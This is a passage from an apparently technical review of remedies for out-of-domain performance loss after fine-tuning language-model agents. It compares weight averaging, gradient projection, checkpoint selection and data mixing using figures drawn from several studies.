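If scores changed in proportion, a model halfway between the two would recover half of the search loss by giving up half of the travel gain. A developer could get the same average scores by sending each request to one of the two models at random, so averaging is useful only when the scores do not change in proportion. For example, a halfway model that scored 55% on travel and 41% on search would keep 82% of the gain and only 17% of the loss. Even that model would be worse on both tasks than the agent trained with MACRO, which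 scored 58.9% on travel and 42.9% on search.

Sun and colleagues compared averaging, mixing in general data, and their own method, gradient projection, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their figures come from safety training, though, with SFT and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

| Test | Before | SFT and DPO | Averaged weights | General data added | Gradient projection |
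|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (safety) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 73.4 | 73.2 | 97.1 |
| WildChat (safety) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 50.0 | 35.2 | 63.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 60.4 | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 70.9 | 70.6 |

The averaged model kept 56% of the gain on StrongReject. It kept 31% of the loss on IFEval, well below the share of the gain it kept, and 61% of the loss on SimpleQA, slightly above that share.

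Xu and colleagues tested averaging after RL, with nine values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 2. After SFT on mathematics, some averaged models scored higher than the fully trained one both in mathematics and on the general tests. After RL, the models that improved on both had $\lambda$ above 1, which puts them further from the starting model than the fully trained one. But the RL models had no OOD loss on average, so there was nothing for averaging to recover. It is still unclear how well averaging works for an agent that has an alignment tax from RL.

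Averaging may bring only a modest benefit. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's weights and outputs change roughly in a straight line during RL with pass/fail rewards. If so, an averaged model should resemble an earlier checkpoint from the same run, and averaging would be most useful to a developer who did not save earlier checkpoints.

### Removing the harmful part of each update

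Gradient projection acts during training. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that determines how an update changes the model. Sun and colleagues take small sets of examples of abilities they want to keep, with 100 to 200 examples per ability, and compute a gradient for each set. They turn these into perpendicular directions $u_1, \dots, u_M$ of length 1, then subtract the part of every training gradient $g$ that lies along them:

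$$\tilde{g} = g - \sum_{j=1}^{M} (g \cdot u_j)\,u_j$$

With two weights, a gradient of (3, 4) and a protected direction of (1, 0), the update becomes (0, 4), which to a first approximation doesn't change the loss on the protected examples. The approximation gets worse as the weights change, so the researchers recalculate the directions every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in SFT. Without recalculation in DPO, the SimpleQA score was 1.5% instead of 3.4%.

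The method nearly eliminated the loss on IFEval while keeping the safety gains, but MMLU fell further than it did with no protection. The choice of examples also matters. In DPO, protecting a direction based on helpful answers left SimpleQA at 1.9%, while protecting one based on truthful answers raised it to 3.2%.

Projection also removes changes that would have helped, because it subtracts a component of the update whether that component would improve or worsen the protected ability. Travel training improved search in the 1.5B and 3B agents under every reward, so protecting search in this way could have prevented part of that improvement. A developer could subtract the component only when it would worsen the protected ability, but Sun and colleagues did not test that version.

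In their SFT runs, projection increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while mixing in general data took 4 hours 5 minutes. The relative slowdown would probably be smaller in RL, where generating rollouts takes much of the time. But each direction has one number per model weight, so for a 7B model it takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. They did not apply the method to RL or task rewards, where gradients are noisier.

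### Choosing a checkpoint on two scores

The simplest remedy is to deploy a different checkpoint. The developer scores every saved checkpoint on two validation sets, one from the training task and one from other tasks, and can reasonably choose between checkpoints by either of two rules. The first is to set a maximum acceptable tax and take the checkpoint with the best in-domain score within that limit. In Hu and colleagues' mathematics run, a limit of one point would select step 600 instead of step 1,200, lowering the in-domain score by only 0.2 points. The second is to take the checkpoint with the highest OOD score among those whose in-domain scores are indistinguishable from the best. Under either rule, the developer needs a separate set of OOD questions to measure the final tax.

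Testing ten checkpoints on 500 search questions apiece takes 5,000 rollouts, compared with about 40,000 in one of Wu and colleagues' training runs. They chose their checkpoints by travel score alone, so the SUM run may have contained a less damaging one.

Stopping early does not always give a better trade-off between gain and tax. When Liu and colleagues extended Sokoban training from 150 to 300 steps after the warm-up, the in-domain gain rose from 35.7 to 68.4 points and the tax only from 3.7 to 4.7. Extending SciWorld training from 150 to 240 steps raised the gain from 20.2 to 41.8 points and the tax from 2.2 to 4.0. In both cases the tax per point gained fell, whereas it rose in the mathematics run. The evidence for using fewer training prompts is even weaker, because search scores varied erratically when Wu and colleagues changed the number of prompts.

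A model can also lose OOD performance during SFT, before RL begins. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) compares the SFT checkpoint that did best on OOD tests with the last SFT checkpoint and the model after RL. On CommonsenseQA, a Llama model scored 81% at the best checkpoint, 62% at the end of SFT and 69% after RL. On GPQA, it scored 44%, 32% and 44%. Measured from the end of SFT, RL has a negative tax on both tests, but it only recovered part of what later SFT had lost on CommonsenseQA and all of it on GPQA. Picking the best checkpoint after the fact inflates its score, though probably not by the full 19 points that separate it from the last SFT checkpoint on CommonsenseQA. A developer who sees OOD scores falling late in SFT should try starting RL from an earlier checkpoint, provided that the model already succeeds often enough at that point to learn from the reward.

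### What to try first

The table lists the remedies roughly from cheapest to most expensive for a developer who has already trained an agent and measured a loss.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Evidence on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Choose another saved checkpoint | Testing only | Helped in one mathematics run; little to gain in Sokoban or SciWorld |
| Average with the starting checkpoint | Testing only | Worked after SFT and DPO; the RL models tested had no loss to recover |
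| Add irrelevant detail and keep reasoning on | A new RL run with longer prompts | Added detail lowered the tax in six of six comparisons |
| Add a KL penalty | A new RL run and a frozen copy of the model | Mixed on training prompts; better with correct answers to old tasks |
| Mix other tasks into RL | A new RL run, suitable data and part of each batch | Removed a 7.6-point loss on a skill close to the added data |
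| Widen the SFT data | New SFT and RL runs | Protected covered environments and hurt the one left out |
| Project gradients | A new RL run, custom code and much more memory | Good results in safety training; untested in RL |

If the developer knows that users will also ask search questions, it makes sense to go straight from the first two remedies to mixing such questions into RL. When the other tasks are unknown, adding detail is a better first choice because the developer does not have to decide in advance which abilities to protect.
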